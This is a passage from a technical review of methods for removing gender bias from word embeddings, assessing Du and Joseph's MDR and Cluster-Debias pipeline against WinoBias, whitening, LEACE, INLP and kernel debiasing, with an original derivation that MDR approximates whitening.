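Du and Joseph also tested whether their vectors reduced bias when used for coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. They used WinoBias, a test set that Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) to find out whether coreference systems rely on gender stereotypes.

WinoBias has 3,160 sentences, each with two people named by their occupations and a pronoun that refers to one of them. It uses 40 occupations and takes its gender stereotypes from US labour statistics, in which women make up 2% of carpenters and 95% of secretaries. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients," the pronoun refers to the physician, which fits the stereotype. Changing *he* to *she* contradicts the stereotype, but the pronoun still refers to the physician.

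That sentence belongs to Type 1, which requires knowledge of the world, such as who is likely to hire whom. In Type 2, grammar is enough. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", *him* can't refer to the secretary, because the sentence would then need *himself*.

The bias score is the system's F1 score on sentences that fit the stereotypes minus its score on those that contradict them. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the system's links that are correct with the share of correct links that it finds. A system passes if it does equally well on both kinds of sentence, for both Type 1 and Type 2. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system that fails the test is biased, but one that passes may still be biased. All three systems they tested failed, with an average gap of 21.1 points.

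Better word vectors can narrow the gap a good deal, but they can't correct the bias that the systems learn from their training text. That text comes from OntoNotes, a standard annotated collection in which more than 80% of the entities referred to by a gendered pronoun are male. Zhao and colleagues replaced the names in the training text with placeholders, then retrained a neural system with various corrections. On Type 1 sentences, the gap was 21.3 points with ordinary GloVe and 7.9 with hard-debiased vectors. Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training text reduced the gap to 5.9 with ordinary GloVe and to 1.1 with hard-debiased vectors.

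### Small gains in coreference

Du and Joseph trained a coreference system with each set of vectors. This time they ran hard debiasing and GN-GloVe themselves, so the comparison is fairer. The OntoNotes column gives the F1 score on ordinary text.

| Vectors | OntoNotes | Contradicts stereotype | Fits stereotype | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 72.49 | 61.00 | 81.54 | 20.54 |
| Hard debiasing | 71.87 | 63.27 | 77.69 | 14.42 |
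| GN-GloVe | 72.69 | 65.47 | 81.42 | 15.95 |
| Cluster-Debias alone | 71.94 | 63.69 | 82.13 | 18.44 |
| MDR alone | 71.93 | 65.72 | 83.59 | 17.88 |
| MDR, then hard debiasing | 71.70 | 66.18 | 79.78 | 13.60 |
| MDR, then Cluster-Debias | 72.01 | 66.73 | 80.66 | 13.93 |

The two pipelines with MDR had the smallest gaps, but they beat plain hard debiasing by only 0.8 and 0.5 points. These differences are too small to rank the three best methods. WinoBias has about 790 test sentences that fit a stereotype and 790 that contradict one, so each score has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points. Du and Joseph also give only one score per embedding and don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

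The full pipeline's one advantage is that it narrowed the gap mainly by raising the score on sentences that contradict a stereotype, from 61.0 to 66.7, while the score on sentences that fit a stereotype fell by 0.9 points. With hard debiasing, more of the reduction came from a lower score on the sentences that fit. Performance on ordinary text hardly changed with any method.

The clustering scores predict these gaps poorly. Cluster-Debias alone reduced k-means accuracy almost to chance but narrowed the gap by only 2.1 points, while MDR alone narrowed it by 2.7 points even though it left the clusters perfectly separable. Du and Joseph acknowledge that their improvement on the embedding tests did not fully carry over, and suggest that embeddings also encode gender in ways that the cluster tests do not detect.

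The choice of coreference system may have limited how much any debiasing method could reduce gender bias. The system, described in *Higher-order Coreference Resolution with Coarse-to-fine Inference* by Lee, He and Zettlemoyer (2018), uses vectors from a language model called ELMo alongside GloVe vectors. ELMo computes a new vector for a word each time it appears, based on the sentence around it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, adding ELMo to an earlier system raised its OntoNotes score from 67.2 to 70.4. Du and Joseph kept the system's original settings and debiased only the GloVe vectors, so the ELMo vectors could still supply gender associations.

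However, when Dawkins used the same system with unaltered ELMo vectors, hard debiasing narrowed the WinoBias gap from 29.0 to 7.4 points, a drop of 74%, compared with 30% in Du and Joseph's experiment. Dawkins trained the system for about 350,000 steps rather than 100,000, and the scores seem to cover only one of the two sentence types. Either difference might have affected the result. Because results vary this much, an advantage of less than one point is weak evidence that unfolding helps.

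### Word similarity and film reviews

Deleting gender information could also damage the vectors for other uses. The vectors' average correlation with five sets of human similarity ratings (multiplied by 100) rose from 56.2 with GloVe to 60.2 with the full pipeline. Hasan and Curry had already found that MDR usually raises such scores for 300-dimensional vectors, so the gain probably comes from the re-embedding rather than the debiasing.

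The results for sentiment analysis were less favourable. Du and Joseph trained a small neural network to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDB collection. Its accuracy was 80.9% with GloVe vectors and 68.5% with vectors from the full pipeline. A different network, trained on a collection of shorter reviews, performed about equally well with both sets of vectors.

Du and Joseph suggest that removing a stereotype dimension may have harmed performance on IMDB. This is possible because the first component of 2,000 words could contain information about sentiment as well as gender. But they don't report IMDB results for MDR or Cluster-Debias alone, so the re-embedding could equally be the cause. MDR also changes the scale of the vectors, which can affect how well a neural network trains. Whatever the reason, a loss of 12.4 points is a serious drawback for a method meant to leave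 other meanings intact.

### Do embedding scores predict bias in applications?

Du and Joseph's mixed results fit a wider pattern. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues compared WEAT scores with bias in applications across hundreds of trained models. They made word2vec and FastText embeddings more or less biased by removing some of the training sentences that fit or contradict a stereotype, or by moving selected word vectors closer together or further apart after training.

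They then measured gaps between groups in English coreference resolution and in hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the coreference gap for word2vec, but no significant correlation for FastText. WEAT had no consistent relationship with the gaps in hate-speech detection. In English, for example, its correlation with the gap in the share of hate speech detected was positive when they adjusted the vectors and negative when they adjusted the training text.

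They left out methods like hard debiasing, reasoning that a method which doesn't change a word's neighbours would lower WEAT scores without reducing bias in applications. The WinoBias results suggest otherwise, since hard debiasing narrowed the gap in tests by Zhao and colleagues, Dawkins, and Du and Joseph, even though it leaves many of the clusters in place. Bias in a pronoun task may depend more on a word's direct association with *he* and *she* than on its neighbours.

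Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, argued that the earlier comparison used mismatched measures, because the standard WEAT lists concern subjects such as mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias concerns occupations. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings, computing WEAT from the WinoBias occupations and pronouns, and found correlations with the WinoBias gap between 0.83 and 0.91. With the standard lists, the correlations were close to zero (−0.22 to 0.11).

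The high correlations partly reflect the design, because Katô and Miyao also adjusted the bias of those embeddings with an expanded version of the WinoBias word lists, which could have affected both scores. Even with matched lists, WEAT had little relationship with gender gaps in hate-speech detection, where correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.33. A WEAT score of zero also did not mean fair treatment, since the coreference system still had a gap of about 0.1 on an F1 scale from 0 to 1, or 10 points on the scale used above.

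*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a similar dependence on the test data for language models. An internal bias score correlated strongly with bias in applications when researchers computed both on the same dataset. When they computed the internal score on WinoBias instead, the correlation disappeared, with an r² of 0.025 on a scale where 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly.

The word lists therefore matter a great deal in Du and Joseph's tests. Their WEAT results cover first names and school subjects, and their k-means results cover the words furthest along the *he*–*she* line. Neither list was chosen to match the occupations in WinoBias, so there was little reason to expect large improvements to carry over.

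### A test for bias through clusters

Clusters might still lead a program to link stereotyped words even when no gendered word is present, as Gonen and Goldberg feared. WinoBias can't detect this, so Dawkins built SoWinoBias to test for it. One version has sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", in which *they* refers to the nurse. The other swaps the two occupations, so that a stereotypically female adjective describes the doctor. Each version has 4,096 sentences, and the bias score is the difference in accuracy between them.

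Dawkins compared several debiased versions of GloVe. RAN moves words apart when their closeness seems to come from a shared gender association. Iterative nullspace projection removes several directions, one after another. The last column shows the SoWinoBias gap when the coreference system also trained on text with the genders swapped.

| Vectors | K-means accuracy | WinoBias gap | SoWinoBias gap | SoWinoBias gap, swapped text added |
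|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 99.8% | 29.0 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard debiasing | 79.0% | 7.4 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 85.3% | 2.3 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN | 80.4% | 19.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 57.1% | 10.0 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

Iterative nullspace projection broke up the clusters the most, but it had the largest SoWinoBias gap when the system trained on ordinary text. GN-GloVe kept strong clusters but had the smallest gap of all when the training text included swapped genders. Dawkins concludes that removing the gender information is neither sufficient nor necessary for reducing this kind of bias.

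These results count against treating a low k-means score as a sign of less harm, even on a test designed around indirect associations. However, the coreference system again received unaltered ELMo vectors, which could carry the associations that the other methods had removed. The gap for hard debiasing also nearly doubled when the swapped text was added, which is hard to explain and suggests that scores vary considerably between training runs. Nobody seems to have run MDR Cluster-Debias on SoWinoBias.

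### Evidence from language models

Researchers have recently studied the same question in large language models. These models don't rely on one fixed vector per word, so the findings are relevant to the general link between measured associations and biased behaviour rather than to MDR.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found that bias scores from two methods were strongly correlated when they used the same measure throughout. For each of the 40 WinoBias occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it for a male pronoun than for a female one, first using the model's next-word probabilities and then its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 in each of four models. Since both methods use the same sentences and ask about the same pronouns, this mainly shows that prompting leaves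 the pattern of bias in place, not that an association score would predict behaviour on a different task.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, found no reliable link between the status that language models associate with surnames and the decisions they make. The study asked eight models how likely people with various Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities, then had them score otherwise identical candidates for jobs, fellowships and other opportunities. Seven models associated elite surnames with high status significantly more than common ones, by as much as 62 percentage points, but the effect on decisions was close to zero for most models. Across models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was only 0.201 (p = 0.633). Eight models are too few to rule out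 a moderate relationship, and class bias may work differently from gender bias.

Correlations between models also don't show what happens when someone reduces a model's bias. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested this in three language models in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They trained each model to give "women" and "men" more equal probabilities as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", then used it to make predictions about credit, employment and income. Gender gaps in these predictions narrowed in most settings, without a significant loss of accuracy. This is evidence that reducing internal bias can make applications fairer, at least when the training questions concern the same subjects as the later decisions. MDR Cluster-Debias isn't tied to a particular task in this way, because it takes its direction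 from the words nearest to *he* and *she*.

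## Does the re-embedding unfold anything?

Du and Joseph attribute part of their pipeline's success to MDR unfolding the manifold, which is premise 4. Better similarity scores and weaker clusters are only indirect evidence for this, because both could have other causes. The mathematics of LLE allows a more direct check. With Hasan and Curry's settings, MDR is very nearly a linear rescaling of the original vectors, and a linear rescaling can't flatten a curve.

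### When neighbours outnumber dimensions

LLE is meant to describe each point by a few neighbours in a nearly flat patch. Goldberg and Ritov (2008), in *LLE with low-dimensional neighborhood representation*, showed that when the number of neighbours, K, is greater than the number of dimensions, D, some set of weights reconstructs every point perfectly, however curved its neighbourhood is. The weights then encode the curvature, and the new coordinates reproduce it.

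One of Goldberg and Ritov's examples is an open ring of 16 points in a plane, with four neighbours per point. Unrolling the ring would give a straight line. When set to produce two coordinates, LLE essentially returned the ring. When set to produce one, it returned the ring's projection onto a line, which puts points from opposite sides of the ring close together. The same happened with 2,000 points on an S-shaped sheet and on a rolled sheet in three dimensions, using 12 neighbours per point.

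Goldberg and Ritov's explanation has two steps. First, LLE's solution with few coordinates is the first few coordinates of its solution with many. Second, when every point can be rebuilt almost perfectly from its neighbours, the original coordinates already fit the weights almost perfectly, so LLE with all D coordinates returns them, apart from a rotation and rescaling. Any solution with fewer coordinates must then be a linear projection of the input. Goldberg and Ritov prove this only informally, as the number of points grows, but cite an exact result for finite data from Wu and Hu's *The LLE and a linear mapping* (2006). Wu and Hu also showed that if LLE has to preserve distances across the whole dataset, it must be a PCA mapping.

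Goldberg and Ritov considered this case unusual because real data typically have more dimensions than each point has neighbours, but MDR uses 1,000 neighbours and at most 300 dimensions. Their remedy is to reduce each neighbourhood to as many dimensions as the output has before computing the weights. This wouldn't help MDR, because its output keeps all the dimensions and there is nothing to reduce.

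### MDR as a single affine map

For MDR, the result can be made more precise. The following derivation is original and does not come from any of these papers.

Let X_1, ..., X_N be the words in the window and x a word to re-embed. Suppose that all N window words count as neighbours of x. In Hasan and Curry's main setting, 1,000 of the 1,001 do, so only the most distant is left out. The program chooses weights that add up to 1 and minimise

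‖x − Σ_j w_j X_j‖² + c Σ_j w_j²,

where c is a penalty that picks one set of weights from the many that would work.

1. Write each weight as w_j = 1/N + v_j. The v_j then add up to zero.
2. Let m be the average of the window words. Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimise becomes ‖(x − m) − Σ_j v_j (X_j − m)‖² + c Σ_j v_j².
3. This is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. If S is the covariance matrix of the window words, the standard solution gives

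w_j = 1/N + (X_j − m)′(N S + c I)⁻¹(x − m).

MDR places the word at y = Σ_j w_j Y_j, where the Y_j are the new coordinates of the window words. Since the Y_j average to zero, the 1/N terms cancel, leaving

y = A(x − m), where A = Σ_j Y_j (X_j − m)′(N S + c I)⁻¹.

The matrix A does not depend on x, so with a fixed penalty every word goes through the same affine map (a linear map plus a shift). This holds for any value of c and any coordinates that LLE finds for the window.

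An affine map can stretch, shear and rotate a shape, but it keeps straight lines straight. If it is invertible, it can't straighten a curve, because its inverse, which is also affine, would then have to bend a straight line. Even if LLE unfolded the window perfectly, the map would not unfold the other words. In Du and Joseph's experiment, the window had only 1,000 of the 362,179 words.

LLE does not unfold the window either when c is very small. With every other window word as a neighbour, each word is rebuilt exactly, and only affine functions of the original coordinates have zero error in LLE's last stage. Given LLE's constraints on variance and correlation, it must therefore return a whitened copy of the original coordinates:

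y = S^(−1/2)(x − m).

Apart from a rotation, which leaves distances and cosines unchanged, MDR is then exactly whitening.

### A parabola stays a parabola

The points (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) on the parabola b = a² illustrate the difference between whitening and unfolding. Each point's neighbours are the other four points, and the penalty shrinks to zero.

The point (0, 0) gets a weight of 2/3 from each of the two points beside it and −1/6 from each end point. These weights add up to 1 and rebuild the point exactly, since 2/3 × (1 + 1) − 1/6 × (4 + 4) = 0. LLE also rebuilds the other points exactly, so it returns a whitened copy of the input. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, with average (0, 2) and variances 2 and 2.8, so whitening subtracts the average and divides the coordinates by √2 and √2.8.

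| Original point | After LLE | Position if unrolled |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 4) | (−1.41, 1.20) | −4.58 |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.71, −0.60) | −1.41 |
| (0, 0) | (0, −1.20) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0.71, −0.60) | 1.41 |
| (2, 4) | (1.41, 1.20) | 4.58 |

The last column gives the distance along the curve, measured in straight segments between successive points. LLE's output does not resemble these distances. The new points still lie on a parabola, b = 1.195a² − 1.195.

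The half-circle in the earlier example came out nearly straight because each point had only two neighbours. If each point had used all four others, LLE would have returned an arc.

### The size of the penalty

In practice c is not zero, and its size depends on the software, which neither Hasan and Curry nor Du and Joseph name. In scikit-learn's LLE code, *Locally Linear Embedding* (Pedregosa and Vanderplas, 2011), c is by default 0.001 times the sum of the squared distances from x to its neighbours. Saul and Roweis's version also divides by K, so with 1,000 neighbours the same constant gives a penalty 1,000 times smaller.

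MDR would be almost exactly whitening with the smaller penalty, and a milder version of it with scikit-learn's default. If LLE roughly whitens the window words, a principal component with variance s ends up with a standard deviation of about s/(s + c/N), compared with 1 under full whitening. For typical words in 300 dimensions, c/N is about 0.6 times the average component variance.

| Variance of component, relative to average | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
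|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The largest of these components starts with about 4.5 times the spread of the smallest and ends with about twice as much.

The penalty also makes the map not exactly affine, because c varies with x in this code. For vectors of length 1, c/N = 0.002(1 − x · m), which is 0.0020 for a word with x · m = 0 and 0.0014 for one with x · m = 0.3. The rule therefore shrinks each component by slightly different amounts for different words, but this effect is small and smooth, and it seems unlikely to unroll a manifold.

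A more important limit is that Du and Joseph don't report K. Their window of 1,000 words followed Hasan and Curry's advice to keep the window close to K, which suggests that they used nearly every window word as a neighbour. Their published code should show whether they did. If they used scikit-learn's default of five neighbours instead, the derivation would not apply. But five neighbours would place each word so crudely that the word-similarity scores would probably have fallen, and they rose.

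### How the earlier results fit

Several of Hasan and Curry's findings make more sense if MDR is roughly whitening. Changing K from 300 to 1,700 made little difference to their scores, though it should have mattered if MDR depended on finding small flat patches. The window always had K + 1 words, so in the affine map K affects only which words supply the average and the covariance.

They also got the best results when the window was barely longer than K. Longer windows give different words different neighbours, so they leave more room for unfolding, but scores were slightly lower with them.

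The scores were also worse with fewer output coordinates. With a small but non-zero penalty, LLE's first coordinates roughly follow the principal components with the most variance, so keeping fewer coordinates discards what the later components encode, much as ordinary PCA does. That would explain why about 25 coordinates were not enough even though word vectors look roughly 25-dimensional locally.

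Even the example of *shore* and *woodland* is consistent with whitening. Re-embedding lowered the cosine of that pair and of *physics* and *proton*, and whitening generally lowers cosines. In Ono and colleagues' GloVe vectors, the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors was 0.192 before whitening and close to zero afterwards.

The starting point of the window had the largest effect on Hasan and Curry's scores, and whitening is also sensitive to the choice of words. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, compared two ways of computing the average and covariance, one counting every word in the vocabulary equally and the other weighting words by their frequency in text. They then measured how well the vectors predicted human ratings of sentence similarity:

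| Vectors | Original | Whitened, equal weights | Whitened, frequency weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| word2vec | about 57 | 56.0 | 66.5 |

The agreement is only partial, because frequency weighting gives the most influence to words like *the*, while Hasan and Curry got poor results from a window at the top of the frequency list. But the two teams used different tasks, and a window of 1,001 words leaves out the rest of the vocabulary.

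The derivation doesn't explain why re-embedding lowered the scores of 50-dimensional vectors, since whitening can help or harm. But it extends to the tangent-space method of Zhao and colleagues. If each local plane fills the whole space, whitened vectors fit every plane perfectly, and that method also reduces to whitening.

### Why whitening could still help debiasing

Du and Joseph's improvements could be real even if MDR unfolds nothing. Cluster-Debias deletes the first principal component of the 2,000 words nearest to *he* and *she*, and rescaling the space can change which component that is.

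Suppose word vectors have two coordinates, one for topic and one for gender. The gendered words differ a lot in gender but even more in topic. Ordinary words, such as those in the MDR window, differ in topic but hardly in gender.

| Coordinate | Variance, ordinary words | Variance, gendered words | Variance, gendered words after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gender | 0.02 | 0.26 | 13 |

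Without whitening, the first principal component of the gendered words is topic, and deleting it leaves their gender information intact. Whitening based on the ordinary words divides each variance by the value in the second column, so gender becomes the first component and deleting that component removes it. PCA after whitening finds the direction in which the gendered words vary most relative to ordinary words. This is a sensible way to look for a gender direction, and it works just as well in a flat space.

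The example depends on using different words for the two steps. If the covariance were computed from the gendered words themselves, whitening would give all their components a variance of 1, and none would stand out.

### LEACE: whiten, delete, undo

*LEACE* (2023) later used whitening explicitly for this purpose. It introduces least-squares concept erasure, which aims to hide an attribute such as gender from every linear classifier while changing the vectors as little as possible. The method relies on a theorem that linear guarding holds if and only if all groups have the same average vector. Linear guarding means that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any of the usual convex measures of error.

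The method has three steps:

1. Whiten the vectors.
2. Delete the direction that joins the two groups' average vectors in the whitened space.
3. Undo the whitening.

In a formula,

r(x) = x − S^(1/2) P S^(−1/2)(x − m),

where m and S are now the average and covariance of the data used to fit the method, and P projects onto the deleted direction. For an attribute with two values, this removes at most one direction.

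Deleting the difference between the two averages without whitening would also make the averages equal, but it would usually change the vectors more. Suppose men's and women's vectors differ on average only in the first of two coordinates. Both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Ordinary deletion sets the first coordinate to zero, with an average squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second coordinate, which is the best linear prediction of the first from the second. This also makes the averages equal, but the average squared change is only 0.36. LEACE moves points at a slant rather than at right angles to the surface on which they land.

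If MDR is close to whitening, Du and Joseph's pipeline performs something like the first two steps of LEACE and leaves out the third, which undoes the whitening. The main difference is that Cluster-Debias uses the first principal component as the direction to remove, instead of the difference between labelled groups. Undoing the whitening wouldn't affect what an unrestricted linear classifier could find, but it would restore most of the original distances between words.

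The *LEACE* experiments used short biographies that the language model BERT had turned into vectors. After *LEACE* removed all linear information about gender from these vectors, logistic regression could predict a person's gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier trained to predict the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it correctly recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 after the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited vectors. Removing the linear information therefore did not make the profession predictions equally accurate for men and women.

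He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the method, and that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the attribute. They also show that equal overall averages can hide differences within subgroups. After they applied LEACE to image vectors from four models, a sensitive attribute was still detectable among images that shared the same label for another attribute. Similarly, a gender difference in word vectors could disappear across the whole vocabulary but persist among, say, medical words.

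### Plain whitening against a nonlinear map

Nobody seems to have compared MDR with whitening, but a similar comparison exists for sentence vectors. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) introduced BERT-flow, a neural network that learns an invertible map from BERT's sentence vectors to a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. The map is nonlinear, so it can bend the space. In *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval* (2021), Su, Cao and colleagues replaced this map with plain whitening. The table shows their scores averaged over seven sets of human similarity ratings.

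| BERT model | Text used for fitting | Original | BERT-flow | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | separate collection | 63.7 | 65.4 | 67.6 |
| Base | test sentences | 63.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Large | separate collection | 62.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| Large | test sentences | 62.6 | 70.8 | 69.0 |

Whitening did better when both methods were fitted on separate text, and slightly worse when they were fitted on the test sentences. The nonlinear map was clearly better only when it was fitted on the test sentences with the large model, where it scored higher on all seven sets. *WhitenedCSE* (Zhuo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also reports nearly equal scores for the base model, with 66.6 for BERT-flow and 66.3 for whitening.

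So even when a method can bend the space, most of its improvement in similarity scores may come from a linear correction. But BERT sentence vectors are more lopsided than GloVe vectors, and these tests did not measure bias.

Whitening can also lower classification accuracy. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports that it did so for all eight models on all seven datasets tested, by up to 11 points on a collection of short film reviews. Whitening may therefore have caused Du and Joseph's loss of 12.4 points on IMDB, although their accuracy on short reviews hardly changed. When every direction has some variance, whitening is reversible and loses no information. A linear classifier with no penalty on its weights could then compensate for it exactly, so the losses probably come from such penalties or from incomplete training.

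### Experiments that could decide

Four controls would show whether MDR's effect on debiasing comes from unfolding:

1. **Whitening in place of MDR.** Whiten the vocabulary using the same window, run Cluster-Debias and repeat the bias tests. A second version should include the penalty c, since scikit-learn's default makes a noticeable difference. If these versions match MDR, there is no need to invoke a manifold. An even simpler check is to fit the best affine map from the original vectors to the re-embedded ones on half of the vocabulary and measure its error on the other half. An error close to zero would mean that MDR had not bent the space.

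2. **Far fewer neighbours than dimensions.** With K at 20 or 30, LLE could no longer rebuild every word exactly, so it would have a chance to unfold the cloud. The window would have to be much larger than 1,000 words, because a small sample contains few close neighbours for most words. If debiasing works better with a small K than with whitening, that would be the first real evidence for premise 4.

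3. **Held-out words.** The words used to choose the deleted direction should not appear in the clustering or classification tests. As He and colleagues note, a fully trained linear classifier must score at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, so such a score says nothing about new data. The overlap in Du and Joseph's k-means test raises a similar problem.

4. **Classifiers retuned to the new scale.** The documentation for scikit-learn's *LocallyLinearEmbedding* discourages using the re-embedded points with methods that are sensitive to scale, and gives SVMs as an example. Du and Joseph's strongest evidence for unfolding is an SVM score.

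The last problem could be serious. An RBF kernel measures the similarity of two vectors as exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), where γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The scikit-learn code gives the 1,000 window words an average squared length of 0.3 in 300 dimensions, so two typical words have a squared distance of about 0.6. With γ = 1/300, their similarity would be 0.998. In the GloVe embedding that Mu and Viswanath studied, the squared distance is about 118, so the same γ gives a similarity of 0.67.

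If every pair of words looks almost identical, an SVM with a fixed limit on each training word's influence behaves much like a rule that assigns a word to the group with the nearer average. This rule would work well after MDR alone, when the two averages are far apart, and fail after a deletion that brings them together. Du and Joseph report SVM scores that follow this pattern, but they don't give γ or say whether they rescaled the vectors first, so the SVM may have been suitably tuned. Choosing γ separately for each set of vectors, using words outside the test, would show whether poor tuning explains the pattern.

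## Is the remaining gender information linear or nonlinear?

According to Premise 3, linear deletion fails because of curvature. If that is right, even a thorough linear method should leave gender information in the vectors that only a nonlinear probe can find. A probe is a classifier trained to predict an attribute, here a word's gender association, from the word's vector. Gonen and Goldberg trained a nonlinear SVM after a single deletion, so their test did not separate linear from nonlinear information. Later studies first deleted everything a linear probe could use, then trained a nonlinear probe on what remained.

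### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presents iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which aims for linear guarding, meaning that no linear classifier can do better than always choosing the most common label. Like the method of Davis and colleagues, INLP trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps until no linear classifier beats chance.

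The procedure ran for 35 rounds on GloVe vectors. It used three groups from the 150,000 most common words: the 7,500 furthest towards *he*, the 7,500 furthest towards *she* and 7,500 neutral ones. It deleted at least 35 of the 300 directions, and perhaps as many as 105, because the classifier in each round had three labels and could use a separate direction for each.

On words the procedure had not used, a linear classifier's accuracy in telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. Nonlinear gender information therefore survives, as premise 3 predicts.

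An RBF-kernel SVM, however, did no better than chance on the same vectors. Gonen and Goldberg used this kind of probe, as did Du and Joseph, whose full pipeline lowered its accuracy to 51.8%. INLP lowered the accuracy about as far without any unfolding, yet the neural network still found a lot of gender information that the SVM missed. Du and Joseph's result is therefore weak evidence that their pipeline removed the nonlinear gender information.

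INLP also broke up the clusters. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues measured the overlap between k-means groups and gender labels on a scale from 0% (unrelated) to 100% (identical), and it fell from 100% to 0.31%. But words kept many of their old neighbours. The correlation between a profession's original gender association and its share of male-labelled neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

### One direction is enough for linear guarding

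*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) replaces INLP's repeated rounds with a single step called mean projection, which averages the male and female word vectors separately and deletes the direction between the two averages. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 50.6%, a level INLP took 14 rounds to reach.

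This fits the theorem behind LEACE, because equal averages are enough for linear guarding. An SVM's boundary depends mainly on the words closest to it, so deleting its direction usually leaves the averages unequal, and INLP has to delete more directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions, but mean projection achieves linear guarding by deleting fewer.

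The neural network reached 81.6% after mean projection, slightly less than after 35 rounds of INLP. The extra deletions evidently did not remove the information the network used.

INLP's deletions had side effects. INLP raised the vectors' correlation with human similarity ratings on SimLex-999 from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection raised it to 0.385. But when Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with 34 deletions in random directions, the correlation rose to 0.478 on average, so the improvement has little to do with gender. They drew the random directions mostly from the components with the most variance, so the effect resembles Mu and Viswanath's linear correction. Mean projection also disturbed the embedding less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours they checked, while INLP changed 43.

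Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, reached linear guarding by a related route, spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL computes the covariance between the word vectors and the gender labels,

Ω = (1/n) Σ x_i z_i′,

where z_i is the label of word i, written as a short vector. It then deletes the k directions in the embedding that covary most with the labels. Deleting one direction left a linear classifier's accuracy unchanged, and deleting two brought it down to 50.2%. A likely reason is that the first direction was roughly the average of all the words, and only the second was the difference between the two groups.

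Polynomial and RBF-kernel SVMs could still predict gender after SAL had deleted 30 directions. With two labels, Ω has at most two columns, so at most two of those directions covary with gender and the other 28 are arbitrary. The result therefore doesn't show that the gender information is spread across many directions.

### A kernel version of hard debiasing

If linear deletion misses nonlinear information, one remedy is to do the deletion in a larger space. A kernel κ(x, y) is a measure of similarity that equals a dot product Φ(x) · Φ(y), where Φ sends each vector to a point in a so-called feature space. For vectors with two coordinates, the kernel (x · y)² corresponds to

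Φ(x) = (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²).

The sum of the first and third coordinates is the squared distance from the origin, so a flat boundary in the feature space can separate the nested rings from the earlier example. The feature space of an RBF kernel has infinitely many dimensions, but a program only needs to compute κ.

Vargas and Cotterell used kernels to test whether hard debiasing is right to treat gender as linear. Since hard debiasing is PCA on gendered pairs, they could replace PCA with kernel PCA, which finds principal components in the feature space:

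1. Map both words of each gendered pair to the feature space and take half their difference.
2. Find the principal components V_k of these differences. Each is a weighted sum of the mapped words, V_k = Σ_i α_i Φ(w_i).
3. Measure any word's position along a component as β_k(w) = Σ_i α_i κ(w_i, w).
4. Replace the similarity of two words z and w with κ(z, w) − Σ_k β_k(z)β_k(w).

If the kernel is the ordinary dot product and there is only one component g, step 4 gives z · w − (z · g)(w · g), which is the dot product of z and w after hard debiasing removes g.

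This produces corrected similarities rather than new word vectors. Getting vectors back means finding a word vector that Φ sends to the corrected point. This is called the pre-image problem, and it may have no solution. In the example above, Φ sends (1, 1) to (1, √2, 1). If gender is the middle coordinate, deleting it gives (1, 0, 1). A matching vector would need x₁² = 1 and x₂² = 1 but x₁x₂ = 0, which is impossible. Vargas and Cotterell developed an approximate solution but ran most of their tests on the corrected similarities.

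| Test | Original | Linear | RBF | Sigmoid | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM accuracy, GloVe | 0.978 | 0.757 | 0.754 | 0.753 | 0.914 |
| SVM accuracy, word2vec | 0.974 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.720 |
| Profession correlation, GloVe | 0.758 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.680 | 0.715 |
| WEAT effect size for career and family, GloVe | 1.749 | 1.160 | 1.166 | 1.165 | 1.443 |

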